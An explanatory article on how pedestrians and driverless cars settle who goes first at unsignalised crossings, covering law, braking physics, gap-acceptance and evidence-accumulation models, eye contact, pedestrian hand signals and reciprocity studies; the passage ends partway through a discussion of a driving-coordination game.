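# How driverless cars yield to pedestrians and negotiate with them

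## When a pedestrian and a driverless car meet at a crossing

Many encounters between driverless cars and pedestrians happen at unsignalised crossings, which are marked or unmarked pedestrian crossings without traffic lights. At these crossings, a human driver and a pedestrian settle who goes first within a few seconds, through a mixture of traffic law, habit, movement and the occasional wave. Engineers designing a driverless car have to decide how much of that mixture the car still needs.

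In an ordinary case, a woman walks up to a zebra crossing while a car approaches at 40 km/h, 60 metres away. If the car keeps that speed, it will reach the crossing point in 5.4 seconds, which is its time to arrival. Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, call this a space-sharing conflict because, to someone watching, two road users seem about to use the same patch of road at the same moment. They need not be on a collision course, since she may well be planning to stop at the kerb. In a complete encounter the two notice each other, each guesses what the other intends, one gives way, the other moves, and both confirm that the conflict is resolved.

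Pedestrians usually look towards an approaching vehicle. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) found that 89% of pedestrians did so in 701 encounters at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich. In *Road user interactions in a shared space setting*, Uttley, Lee and colleagues studied 66 encounters between pedestrians and drivers in a British car park and found that a pedestrian's failure to look towards the driver caused the greatest uncertainty. Sometimes only one of the two notices the other. For example, a driver may see a pedestrian walking towards the road with her eyes on her phone, unaware of the conflict the driver has to resolve.

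The driver and the pedestrian try to guess what the other will do throughout the approach, and the useful clues change as they get closer. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, describe a virtual-reality experiment by Theisen and colleagues in which head movements were the main early sign that a pedestrian meant to cross, while walking speed mattered more later. Then either the driver gives way by lifting off the accelerator, or the pedestrian does by staying on the kerb. If the car slows, the pedestrian leans forward and starts to walk, perhaps raising a hand in thanks, and the driver holds back until the pedestrian is clear.

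Real encounters are often less complete than this. Pipkorn and colleagues, whose work Lee and Domeyer also summarise, found that driver and pedestrian exchanged cues in 60% of encounters, usually near the beginning. Later, only one of them was still signalling. Confirmation is therefore the part most likely to be missing or one-sided.

Implicit communication is what others can infer about a vehicle's intention from its speed, braking and position. Explicit communication is a signal that someone makes only to inform, such as a wave or flashed headlights. Markkula and colleagues separate the two by asking whether the behaviour also changes the road user's own movement or perception. Braking is implicit because it slows the car as well as showing the woman that it may stop, while a wave is explicit because it has no effect on the car. *Interaction Between Road Users* (2013), a study of traffic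 recorded in Britain, describes drivers offering space to others partly through their position on the road. Eye contact is harder to classify. A driver has to look in order to see, so looking is implicit under Markkula and colleagues' definition, but many writers list eye contact with the explicit signals.

### Law, local norm and courtesy

Yielding means slowing or stopping so that another road user can go first, whether or not the law requires it. The law, the local norm and considerate behaviour may differ on when a car should yield. The local norm is what road users in a place usually do and expect of each other.

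Right of way is the legal right to go first. In California, where many robotaxis operate, section 21950 of the Vehicle Code requires a driver to yield to a pedestrian "crossing the roadway within any marked crosswalk" (Public.Law, *Vehicle Code section 21950*, last verified in July 2026). The same duty applies in an unmarked crosswalk at an intersection, which is roughly the continuation of the pavement across the road, so the law covers many corners without painted stripes. A driver approaching a pedestrian in either kind of crosswalk must take all due care and slow down, or do whatever else the pedestrian's safety requires.

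Pedestrians also have duties. They may not suddenly leave the kerb and enter the path of a dangerously close vehicle, or delay traffic unnecessarily while in the crosswalk. Drivers still owe a duty of care to a pedestrian who breaks these rules. Police may stop a pedestrian for breaking them only when a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of collision.

Whether a driver must stop depends largely on the meaning of "crossing". On a literal reading, a pedestrian who waits on the kerb is not yet crossing the roadway within the crosswalk, so the driver doesn't have to stop until she steps into it. A driverless car that followed only the literal text would therefore drive past people waiting at the kerb and brake only when someone stepped out.

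The City of San Ramon's *additional vehicle code sections*, a local summary of the state's rules, explains that pedestrians outside a crosswalk must instead yield to any traffic near enough to be a hazard, though drivers must still take care. It also says that when a vehicle has stopped for a pedestrian, those behind it must stop too and may not pass, because the stopped vehicle can hide the pedestrian from a driver who pulls out to overtake.

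Courtesy, as distinct from yielding, means doing more than the law requires to make another person's crossing easier, whether by yielding or in some other way. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Modeling Interactions of Multimodal Road Users in Shared Spaces* (2021), which draws on data from a street area in Hamburg without explicit traffic rules, applies it to any road user who slows and eventually stops to give others priority. The two meanings coincide where no rule assigns priority, but a driver who stops at a zebra crossing as the law requires is courteous only in the broader sense.

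The counts by Lee and colleagues show that drivers yield less than the law requires in some places and more in others. At a zebra crossing in Munich, where pedestrians have priority, 73% of vehicles slowed for the person under observation and 55% stopped. The other 45% were not necessarily breaking the law, because a car can yield by slowing alone, and some pedestrians stood where their intention was hard to read. The 14% who drove past the pedestrian are a better indication of drivers taking priority that was not theirs. At intersections where drivers had priority, 21% stopped anyway in Munich, 9% in Athens and 7% in Leeds. On a Munich street where people crossed away from any crossing, none of 25 vehicles slowed. The samples are small, especially the last one, but they suggest that a car programmed to match the law exactly would yield more often than human drivers in some places and less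 often in others.

### How much road a stop takes

Whichever standard the car follows, it needs enough distance to brake. If it slows at a constant rate *a* from a starting speed *v*, it stops after *v*/*a* seconds. Its average speed while braking is half the starting speed, so it travels *v*²/(2*a*). At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), gentle braking at 2 m/s² stops the car in about 31 metres and 5.6 seconds, while hard braking at 6 m/s² stops it in about 10 metres.

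| Speed | Gentle braking (2 m/s²) | Hard braking (6 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 17 m, 4.2 s | 6 m, 1.4 s |
| 40 km/h | 31 m, 5.6 s | 10 m, 1.9 s |
| 50 km/h | 48 m, 6.9 s | 16 m, 2.3 s |

These figures leave out reaction time, during which the car keeps its full speed. At 40 km/h, every half second of delay adds 5.6 metres, whether the driver is slow to brake or the software is still classifying the object ahead as a person or something else. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so going from 30 to 50 km/h nearly triples it.

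The formula shows when a car must begin braking to stop gently for the woman at the zebra crossing. At 40 km/h, it must start at least 31 metres away, 2.8 seconds before it would reach her. If she steps off the kerb when the car is only 20 metres away, it must brake at 3.1 m/s² to stop in time, and a half-second delay raises that to 4.3 m/s², which passengers would certainly feel. A car that waits until it is certain she will cross can therefore no longer stop gently, while one that brakes on a guess will sometimes stop for someone who is standing at the kerb only to look at her phone.

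Driving on is sometimes more considerate than stopping. From 60 metres away, the car passes the crossing in 5.4 seconds if it keeps going, but takes 8.2 seconds to come to rest if it holds its speed and then brakes gently at the last opportunity. On an otherwise empty road, a cautious pedestrian who waits for a complete stop would have crossed sooner if the car had driven on. If there is a line of traffic behind the car, stopping may spare her a long wait. She still has the right of way once she is in the crosswalk, but these differences matter a good deal where the law lets the car choose whether to stop.

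### Where robotaxis carry passengers

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, now make such decisions in large numbers. Waymo, which Google's parent company Alphabet owns, reached 14 US cities in September 2026 when it began admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas and cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix and over 3,600 in total. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to the regulator's data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). In October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone with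 the company's app could now ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, and Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported larger service areas in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. Driverless vehicles also run in China, where most publicly documented deployments appear to have no dedicated external signals, according to Tran, Dey and Tomitsch's *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

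### What the missing driver takes away

If the car at the zebra crossing is driverless, the woman can still see how it moves, but she has no driver's gaze or gestures to read and no driver to thank or blame.

When a driver's face is turned towards a pedestrian, it is evidence that he has seen her, and she can have that evidence before he brakes. A driverless car's sensors, as Markkula and colleagues point out, do not usually turn visibly towards what they detect, so only the car's movement can give her implicit evidence that it has detected her. Until the car slows, she cannot tell whether it has failed to detect her or has detected her and is going to carry on.

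How much pedestrians rely on a driver's gaze is hard to measure. Lee and colleagues planned to record eye contact but dropped the category after a pilot because roadside observers could not identify it with certainty. When they asked pedestrians instead, about half of those questioned in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver, while 27% of pedestrians reported eye contact from the driver. People's memory of a crossing they have just made is weak evidence of where they looked, but it suggests that a sizeable minority would miss having a driver to look at.

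Gestures are rarer still. In the same observations, about 4% of drivers made a hand gesture, nobody honked, and two flashed their lights. But those streets had speed limits of around 50 km/h and the observers avoided rush hour. People may gesture more at lower speeds or when both parties have stopped. Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area*, studied video of drivers yielding to pedestrians. They found that gestures were more common in ambiguous situations than in regulated ones, and that drivers used them to sort out who should go first. This fits earlier research summarized by Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025) in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, which found that pedestrians read a vehicle's motion first and then look for explicit confirmation, especially when the motion leaves them in doubt. Gestures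 can therefore matter in a few difficult cases even if they are rare on average. When a car and a pedestrian have both stopped and each is waiting for the other, a driver can wave the pedestrian across. A stationary driverless car looks the same whether it is yielding, waiting for traffic or broken down, and designers of external signals hope to make the difference clear.

The pedestrians in the Boston video used gestures to thank drivers at the end of an encounter, and people also make rude gestures at drivers who cut them off. With a robotaxi, neither kind of gesture reaches anyone who made the driving decision, and often there is no passenger to see it. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California. A pedestrian with a complaint has to take it to the company.

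Tran and colleagues note that in early ghost-driver studies, in which a hidden human drives a car that looks driverless, pedestrians mostly continued to use the car's slowing, stopping and edging forward as cues. Many people do not notice that the driver seems to be missing. In one such experiment, by Berge and colleagues, 30% of cyclists noticed unprompted, and 98% did when the experimenters drew their attention to it. In another, by Harkin and colleagues, only 18.7% of road users correctly identified the vehicle as automated, although pedestrians and cyclists turned their heads towards it more often than towards an ordinary car and started crossing sooner. Lee and Domeyer, who report both results, take them as a sign that human-like driving makes people less likely to treat automated cars differently. Many pedestrians will therefore judge a robotaxi's braking by what they have learned from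 human drivers on the same street.

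## How pedestrians judge whether an approaching vehicle will stop

If an approaching car is far enough away, a pedestrian can cross in front of it whether or not it yields. Gap acceptance is her decision that the space before the next vehicle is long enough to cross in, and her critical gap is the shortest gap she will accept. *Wait or cross?* (2026), which deals with pedestrians facing platoons of automated trucks, treats a gap as safe if the vehicle's time to arrival exceeds the time she takes to cross. The difference between the two is her safety margin. At an ordinary walking speed of 1.3 m/s, she takes 2.7 seconds to cross a single lane 3.5 metres wide.

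However, the pedestrian has to judge the car's time to arrival, or something that stands in for it, from the image of the car in her eye.

### Distance, speed and the growing image

As a car approaches, its image on a pedestrian's retina grows at a rate researchers call looming. A car of width *w*, seen head-on at distance *D*, covers an angle of roughly *w*/*D*. At speed *v*, that angle grows at a rate of about *wv*/*D*². Because the distance is squared, looming stays low for most of the approach and then rises steeply. In *Explaining unsafe pedestrian road crossing behaviours using a Psychophysics-based gap acceptance model*, Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2022) calculate that looming for a car at 30 mph (48 km/h) increases slowly as the car moves from 100 metres away to 20, and sharply after that.

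The same formula shows how speed can mislead her. A car that is *T* seconds away is at distance *vT*, so its looming is about *w*/(*vT*²). If two cars will arrive at the same moment, the faster one is farther away and looms less. If she judges by looming or distance, she will accept a shorter time gap in front of the faster car.

People behaved this way in the experiment that Tian and colleagues analysed. Sixty participants aged 19 to 34 stood in a room-sized simulator at the University of Leeds, with a street projected around them. Two cars drove along a single lane at the same constant speed, and participants walked between them if they felt comfortable doing so. The table gives the share of trials in which they crossed.

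| Time gap | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4.2% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| 3 s | 23.6% | 26.1% | 27.7% |
| 4 s | 44.7% | 48.3% | 58.8% |
| 5 s | 69.4% | 75.4% | 82.9% |

About half of young adults crossing one lane will take a gap of four seconds, and about three quarters will take a gap of five. Accepted gaps are longer on real streets, though many streets are wider than the simulator's single lane and take longer to cross. *Exploration of Pedestrian Gap-Acceptance Behavior at Selected Locations* (Brewer, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2006) reports 85% acceptance at gaps of between 5.3 and 9.4 seconds, based on crossings at 42 sites in seven US states.

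Participants did not walk faster in front of the faster cars to make up for the time they had lost. They took a little over three seconds to cross, so in a three-second gap, 80% to 91% of those who tried would still have been in the road when the car arrived, and the share rose with speed. In a five-second gap, the average safety margin fell only slightly, from 1.21 seconds at 25 mph to 1.10 at 35 mph. The larger effect of speed is that more people cross, and a faster car would hurt them more if it hit them. Nobody could be injured in the simulator, and the cars never braked as real drivers might, so the absolute numbers probably overstate the danger.

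Researchers disagree about why speed has this effect. The oldest explanation is that people judge by distance and largely ignore speed. *Crossing roads safely*, which describes two simulator experiments with adults aged 30 to over 75, concluded that every age group chose gaps mainly by distance. But distance alone does not explain the Leeds data. There, 28% of participants crossed in front of a car three seconds away at 35 mph, and 45% crossed in front of one four seconds away at 25 mph, although both cars were about 45 metres away.

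Looming fits better because it depends on both distance and speed. With the simulator's dimensions, the image of a car four seconds away grows by about 0.76 degrees per second at 25 mph and 0.52 at 35 mph. On the line that Tian and colleagues fitted, the chance of crossing is 50% at about 0.64 degrees per second, which is between those two values. In the table, the crossing rate is just under half at 25 mph and well over half at 35 mph. Their looming model also fitted the choices better than a conventional model with separate terms for speed and time gap, despite having one fewer parameter.

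Petzoldt (2014), as discussed by Tian and colleagues, proposed instead that pedestrians estimate time to arrival but that speed distorts their estimates. People generally think an approaching object will arrive sooner than it does, and the error is larger for slow objects. However, Beggiato and colleagues found that speed affected people's estimates differently from their crossing decisions, which is odd if they base the decisions on the estimates.

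A more recent view is that this supposed error is sensible. In *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024), simulated pedestrians with human-like visual noise learned the best crossing policy they could, and they too accepted shorter time gaps in front of faster cars. This was probably because, at a given time gap, their estimates of arrival time varied more for slower cars, so they were more cautious with them. For car designers, all of these explanations lead to much the same forecast, that at a given time to arrival, more people will step out in front of a faster car, which also needs more distance to stop.

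### How evidence builds up to a decision

Evidence-accumulation models, which psychologists developed for simple laboratory choices, predict when a pedestrian will start to cross and account for a car that changes speed as it approaches. A table of accepted gaps gives only the share of people who cross. The models treat the decision as a running total of evidence that it is safe to go. The total rises while crossing looks safe and falls while it looks unsafe, and the pedestrian steps out when it reaches a threshold.

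Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, write the total *A* as

d*A*/d*t* = −*αA* + *s*(*t*) + noise

Here *s*(*t*) is the evidence at this instant, positive when the gap looks comfortable and negative when it doesn't. The term −*αA* makes old evidence fade, so favorable evidence from three seconds ago counts for less than what the pedestrian sees now. Because of the noise, the same person facing the same car twice may cross at different moments, or cross one time and not the other.

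The instantaneous evidence depends on an adjusted time to arrival. Pekkanen and colleagues assume that a pedestrian expects cars to travel at 50 km/h and estimates a car's arrival time partly from that speed and partly from its real speed. In their fit, the expectation had a weight of 0.75. A car travelling at 50 km/h that is 4.6 seconds away is 64 metres off and seems 4.6 seconds away. At 25 km/h, a car with the same arrival time is only 32 metres off. A car at the expected speed would cover that distance in 2.3 seconds, so the weighted average makes the slower car seem 2.9 seconds away. The pedestrian therefore hesitates in front of the slower car, although she has just as long to cross. The exact weight is uncertain because changes in some of the model's parameters can offset changes in others.

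The adjusted time also includes a bonus when the car is visibly slowing and another when it gives an explicit signal, such as flashing its headlights. A signal makes the most difference when the gap is short, because people facing a long gap will cross anyway.

Pekkanen and colleagues fitted the model to 20 people who wore virtual-reality headsets and pressed a button to cross. They then applied it to 40 people who walked across the Leeds simulator, re-estimating only two of its parameters. In both cases, its predictions of the average crossing time were off by a little under 0.4 seconds. Its clearest fault was that it sometimes predicted that people would step out in front of cars that were already too close, which hardly any real participant did.

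### Why people go early or late

When a car yields, some pedestrians start crossing at once, while it is still far off, and others wait until it has almost stopped. Few start in between. Pekkanen and colleagues found this pattern in both of their experiments, and they cite Schneemann and Gohl (2016) and Dey and colleagues (2020) as having found it earlier.

The car's braking makes little difference to the early group, who judge the gap long enough to cross even if the car keeps its speed. Everyone else faces a car that is slowing but still getting closer, and its apparent time to arrival, the distance divided by the speed at that instant, keeps falling for several seconds. The last column of the next table gives this time for one of the yielding cars in the Leeds experiment. The car starts braking from 30 mph when it is 38.5 metres away and stops 2.5 metres short of the pedestrian.

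| Time since braking began | Speed | Distance | Apparent time to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 48 km/h | 38.5 m | 2.9 s |
| 1 s | 39 km/h | 26.4 m | 2.4 s |
| 2 s | 30 km/h | 16.7 m | 2.0 s |
| 3 s | 21 km/h | 9.5 m | 1.6 s |
| 4 s | 12 km/h | 4.8 m | 1.4 s |
| 5 s | 3 km/h | 2.7 m | 2.9 s |
| 5.4 s | 0 km/h | 2.5 m | unlimited |

For four seconds after the car begins to yield, the time gap seen by a pedestrian waiting on the kerb keeps shrinking. A pedestrian who rejected a gap of 2.9 seconds at the start has no reason to accept one of 1.6 seconds. The gap starts to grow only in the last second and a half, and then it grows very fast. In the model, the pedestrian's evidence for crossing therefore falls through the middle of the approach and rises sharply at the end.

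A pedestrian who relied only on apparent time to arrival would wait until the car had almost stopped. Participants crossed somewhat sooner, and the model matched their timing only when it included the effect of deceleration itself. Pekkanen and colleagues take this as evidence that pedestrians recognise an intention to yield, or at least perceive deceleration, which is nearly the same thing in this setting. The late crossings happened earlier when the car braked harder.

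Pedestrians also hesitate when the car is not yielding, often slowing down as they approach the road even when the gap is long enough to cross safely. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, attribute this to noisy eyesight and the unequal consequences of misjudging the gap. Suppose a pedestrian thinks the car is four seconds away, but it could as easily be three or five. She gains little if it arrives a second later than she expects, but it could kill her if it arrives a second sooner. Her uncertainty therefore inclines her to slow down and look for longer, even though the error is equally likely in either direction. In the paper's model, pedestrians who cross in front of the car also walk faster than they need to, as real pedestrians do.

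Markkula and colleagues built many versions of their model and compared them with 7,200 crossing trials. The model produced the two clusters of crossing times only when the simulated pedestrian both combined successive noisy glimpses into a running estimate and accumulated evidence before acting. They also linked the pedestrian simulator to a driving simulator and had 32 pairs of people meet at a crossing 1,280 times. The model was not fitted to these encounters, but it predicted well how the car's initial time gap and a zebra crossing changed who went first.

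The evidence for these models is narrower than the number of papers suggests. The crossing shares from Tian and colleagues, the second test by Pekkanen and colleagues and the 7,200 trials all come from the same Leeds experiment. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic, 23 of which share an author with the review. It finds that accumulation often describes the timing of responses better than a fixed delay or threshold, but does not consistently beat other kinds of model. In one comparison it covers, by Tian and colleagues (2025), an accumulation model reused without refitting matched pedestrians' behaviour in fewer conditions than a simpler perceptual-threshold model did. In most of the 28 publications, the model was never tested on new data.

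Ma and colleagues (2026) gave pedestrians a mental task while they decided whether to cross. The task's effect was best explained by a model in which pedestrians responded more weakly to the evidence, and recordings of brain activity supported this. If so, a distracted pedestrian, such as one looking at a phone, may see the car slow and still take longer to act on it.

### How much eye contact matters

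None of these models includes the driver's face, yet they predict fairly well when people cross, although participants in a simulator have no real driver to look at. Lee and colleagues recorded few gestures by drivers in their street counts, which also suggests that most pedestrians manage without an explicit signal. Many people still feel that they cross once the driver has seen them, and the counts can't show whether they are right because they leave out glances.

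A pedestrian must be within roughly ten metres of a driver to see whether he is looking at her or down the road, and a car still travelling at 25 mph covers that distance in 0.9 seconds. To tell the difference, she has to see his iris shift by about three millimetres, and normal eyesight resolves detail of about one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree). At 45 metres, when a car at 25 mph is four seconds away, the whole iris, about 12 millimetres across, covers only about 0.9 minutes of arc and is a barely visible dot. Reflections on the windscreen and darkness shorten the range further, although she can see which way the driver's head is turned from farther away and may remember that as eye contact.

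Eye contact in the strict sense therefore comes too late to explain the early crossings. It could matter for the late ones, when the car is close and slow and the pedestrian is waiting to be sure. Records of where people look are consistent with this but do not prove it. In *Street crossing behavior in younger and older pedestrians*, an eye-tracking experiment with traffic on a screen, people's gaze clustered on the vehicles and on the place where they expected vehicles to appear. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which pedestrians looked towards the driver's head or the vehicle's movement. However, a person can look towards the windscreen without learning anything from it, and someone watching the front of a car for signs of braking also has the driver in view.

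Rothenbücher and colleagues tested this more directly in 2016 by hiding the driver in the original ghost-driver study. If pedestrians needed eye contact, they should have refused to cross. According to Motamedi and colleagues, most pedestrians stepped out in front of the car without hesitating, and they grew more cautious when it drove more aggressively. They expected it to drive safely and were also more forgiving of its mistakes.

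This is good evidence that pedestrians can manage without seeing a driver's eyes when the car moves in a familiar way. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to software that brakes unlike a person, because a human was driving throughout. The pedestrians also encountered the car only briefly and as a novelty, and people who see driverless cars every day may come to treat them differently.

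People can find eye contact reassuring even when it does not determine when they step out. Tran and colleagues note that a visible driver's eye contact and gestures support familiarity, acceptance and trust. Xu and colleagues describe a field study by Pecchini and Giuliani in which deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians sought direct visual contact with drivers and used their hands to get them to slow down or stop. These pedestrians were also more apprehensive about starting to cross. In Xu and colleagues' own virtual-reality experiment with 32 participants, the 16 who were deaf or hard of hearing spent more time looking at the automated car than the others did. So even if as many people cross in front of a driverless car as in front of a human driver, some of them could feel less at ease.

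### Children, older people and people with poor sight

The speed problem is more dangerous for older people because they walk more slowly. Someone walking at 0.9 m/s, a slow but not unusual pace in old age, needs 3.9 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide, so a four-second gap leaves almost no time to spare. Many older people allow for this. In *The effects of aging on street-crossing behavior*, older participants chose longer gaps on average than younger ones and set off sooner. But they accepted shorter gaps as the cars' speed increased, which put them at higher risk at the speeds where a collision does the most harm. *The role of perceptual, cognitive and motor abilities in street-crossing decisions* describes earlier research in which older people missed many safe chances to cross when cars were slow. A driverless car that approaches slowly may therefore end up waiting for an older pedestrian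 who had plenty of time to cross.

Older people take some account of a car's speed. *Research on Pedestrian Crossing Decision Models and Predictions Based on Machine Learning* found that they were less likely to cross when a car at a given distance was moving faster. They were almost certain to cross once the nearest vehicle was more than 95 metres away, compared with 75 metres for middle-aged adults. They may also spend less time watching the car, which would make a slight reduction in speed easier to miss. The eye-tracking experiment found that older participants looked down more often, and people need longer to plan their steps as they age.

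The evidence on children is inconclusive. *Developmental differences across the lifespan in the use of perceptual information* found that children, adults and older adults all preferred larger gaps. Children's odds of accepting a given gap were 1.23 times those of adults, but the uncertainty ranged from 0.59 to 2.59, so children could be bolder, more careful or about the same. The clearer difference was again among older adults, who accepted more small gaps and fewer large ones than younger adults did. This comparison of accepted gaps therefore doesn't give designers a reason to make a car more careful around children, though there are other reasons to do so, such as children's unpredictability and their small size behind parked cars.

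People with poor sight can only partly use most of the cues described in this section, or cannot use them at all. Blurred vision makes the growth of a distant image harder to detect. If Markkula and colleagues are right about noise and unequal stakes, blurred vision should also make people hesitate longer and pass up usable gaps. A blind pedestrian has to rely largely on hearing, which, as Xu and colleagues note, helps people judge the direction and distance of a hazard. She can hear a car coming, but a quiet electric car that has stopped to let her cross may be inaudible, and she cannot see a driver wave or a light on the bumper.

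## What pedestrians give back to a vehicle that lets them cross

A driver who yields to a pedestrian loses a few seconds, but fewer if the pedestrian crosses promptly. The pedestrian may also nod or wave, think better of the driver, or yield to someone else the next time she drives. A driverless car can benefit from only some of these responses.

### The rewards and how researchers measure them

| What the pedestrian gives | How researchers measure it |
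|---|---|
| An earlier start | The car's distance and speed when she steps out |
| A quicker crossing | Her walking speed, compared with an unhurried crossing |
| Thanks | Roadside counts of people who nod, wave or smile |
| A better opinion | Interviews and ratings, or a key that people hold down while crossing feels safe |
| Yielding later | The share of people who give way after someone has given way to them |

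Pedestrians save the car the most time when they start crossing early. The yielding car in the Leeds experiment braked from 30 mph (48 km/h) and stopped after 5.4 seconds. If the pedestrian steps out as the braking begins and takes 2.7 seconds to cross the lane, she is clear while the car is still 11 metres away and moving at 24 km/h. If the car then speeds up at the same rate as it slowed, it loses about 1.4 seconds in all, compared with about 8 seconds if she waits for it to stop before crossing.

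A driver's gesture can prompt pedestrians to start crossing sooner. Mori and Yano (2018) gave way to pedestrians they happened to meet at unsignalised crossings in Japan, in an experiment summarised by 吉田, 米塚 and colleagues. When the driver signalled to them to go, pedestrians tended to start crossing while the car was farther away or moving faster. Eye contact also affects how safe people feel. In *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (2022), participants watched videos of an approaching car and held down a key whenever they thought it was safe to cross. They held it down for more of the time when the driver was looking at them, though none of them had to cross a real road.

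Hurrying is harder to interpret, because it may reflect caution as much as consideration. Markkula and colleagues' simulated pedestrians also walked faster than they needed to in front of a car, although the simulation included only uncertainty about when the car would arrive, not courtesy. Speeding up from 1.3 to 1.5 m/s also shortens a one-lane crossing by only about 0.4 seconds.

Counts of thanks have a similar weakness. Savelyev and Geller (2025), in *Behavioral Observations of a University Crosswalk*, recorded 1,586 cases in which a vehicle stopped for a pedestrian at one of two crossings. Older people were more likely to express gratitude, and people who were on campus, using a phone or not smiling were less likely to. A car may therefore get few waves because of where it drives, such as near a university, rather than how it yields.

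### Signals that make drivers stop

Pedestrians also signal before a driver has decided to yield. *The effects of pedestrian gestures on driver yielding at crosswalks* points out that researchers rarely study what pedestrians can do to be safer. There are, however, a few field experiments.

In 2015, Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier tested how a pedestrian's stare affects drivers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings* describes how four students, two men and two women, waited at four crossings on city streets. They looked either at the driver's face until the car stopped or passed, or just above the driver's head. Among 2,560 drivers, the stare raised the share who stopped from 55.1% to 67.7%. A year later, Guéguen and colleagues reported that a smile also made drivers more likely to stop.

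The psychologists suggest that drivers may take eye contact as a silent order to stop, or that it briefly makes the two strangers friendlier. But a driver who brakes gently has to start before he can see where someone's eyes are pointing, so part of the effect may have come from how the students held their heads or stood. An older field experiment found the opposite for pedestrians who were already walking. Cars went through more slowly when the pedestrian looked straight ahead across the road, perhaps because drivers could not count on him to stop.

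A raised hand is visible from much farther away. Crowley-Koch and colleagues (2011) compared two gestures at uncontrolled crosswalks in the United States, an arm extended in front of the body and a hand raised with the palm towards the driver. Both increased yielding, but the raised hand increased it more. 福島's *市街地の無信号横断歩道における横断挙動の基礎的分析*, an analysis of crossings near Ehime University, reports that Taniguchi and colleagues (2016) found that eye contact together with a raised hand made more vehicles stop in Japan.

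Two Japanese police forces have published their own counts. Saitama Prefectural Police's *横断時はサインでお知らせ*, a leaflet about signalling when you cross, gives figures from three months of 2021. Ibaraki Prefectural Police's *信号機のない横断歩道での事故防止* (2025) reports a test in which someone stood at the edge of each of three crossings 100 times without giving a hand signal and 20 times while giving one.

| Signal | Stopped without it | Stopped with it | Sample |
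|---|---|---|---|
| Stare (Guéguen and colleagues) | 55.1% | 67.7% | 2,560 drivers |
| Raised hand (Saitama) | 49.8% | 85.5% | 1,867 vehicles without, 290 with |
| Hand signal and eye contact (Ibaraki) | 44.3% | 88.3% | 300 trials without, 60 with |

Both forces wanted to persuade people to raise their hands, and they made far fewer observations with the signal than without it. Still, their results are close, and both show a very large difference. In Saitama, the rate with a raised hand varied between 77% and 93% from month to month but never came near the rate without one.

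Since April 2021, Japan's official traffic guidance has advised pedestrians to raise a hand or otherwise make their intention clear, but hardly anyone raises a hand. In Honda's *歩行者は信号機のない横断歩道を渡る時に手を上げているか？* (2025), observers watched a crossing in Chofu, Tokyo, for an hour and a half and saw 15 of 1,257 pedestrians do so. A driverless car should recognise the gesture, but if it waits for one before yielding, it will drive past nearly everybody.

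Where a pedestrian stands may influence yielding more than her hand gestures do. 福島 also cites Fujita and colleagues (2022), who found that more vehicles stop for people who wait close to the carriageway, and a Japanese survey published in 2023 found that position influenced yielding more than behaviour did. *Exploration of Pedestrian Assertiveness and Its Association with Driver Yielding Behavior* (Shaon, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) suggests that yielding may also depend significantly on how assertive pedestrians are when they arrive at a crosswalk. But pedestrians may be assertive because the car is already slowing.

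### Whether thanks makes a driver yield again

In October 2020, the Yamagata Prefectural Police in northern Japan started a campaign that asks pedestrians to bow or wave to drivers who stop (*「交通安全ありがとう運動」の実施について（通達）*, 2020). The police expected that drivers who felt their stop had helped someone would obey the yielding rule more often. A later police order, *「交通安全ありがとう運動」の更なる深化について（通達）* (2023), reports that the share of vehicles stopping at unsignalised crossings rose from 24.8% in 2020 to 53.6% in 2023, and attributes part of the rise to the campaign.

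The figures come from the Japan Automobile Federation's yearly survey. Yamagata's rate had already risen from 7.6% in 2018 to 20.4% in 2019, before the campaign asking pedestrians to bow began, while the police were also cracking down on drivers who failed to give way. It is impossible to say how much the bowing added without comparing Yamagata to a similar prefecture that had no campaign.

*An Effect of “Active Enlightening Activity” for Stop Regulation at Un-signalized Crosswalk* (Yamazaki, Yasukawa and Aikawa, 2022) describes a trial in Toyota City of a roadside activity that combined eye contact with drivers and a posted message reading "Thank you for stopping!" More drivers gave pedestrians priority, but the eye contact may have caused the increase. The message was also effectively a request to drivers who had not yet stopped.

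The best evidence that messages help comes from a laboratory game between drivers. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had pairs of online participants steer small robot cars towards each other along a single-lane road. Each pair played ten rounds. Participants earned up to $1.50 a round for arriving quickly, and a car that left the road to let the other pass lost 75% of its speed.

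If an unobstructed run is worth *b* and swerving reduces that payoff by *c*, two players who take turns swerving average *b* − *c*/2 each per round. They get only *b* − *c* each if both swerve every time, and nothing if both go straight and collide. Taking turns is direct reciprocity, in which someone returns a favour to the person who did it. One player has to give way first, with no guarantee of getting anything back.

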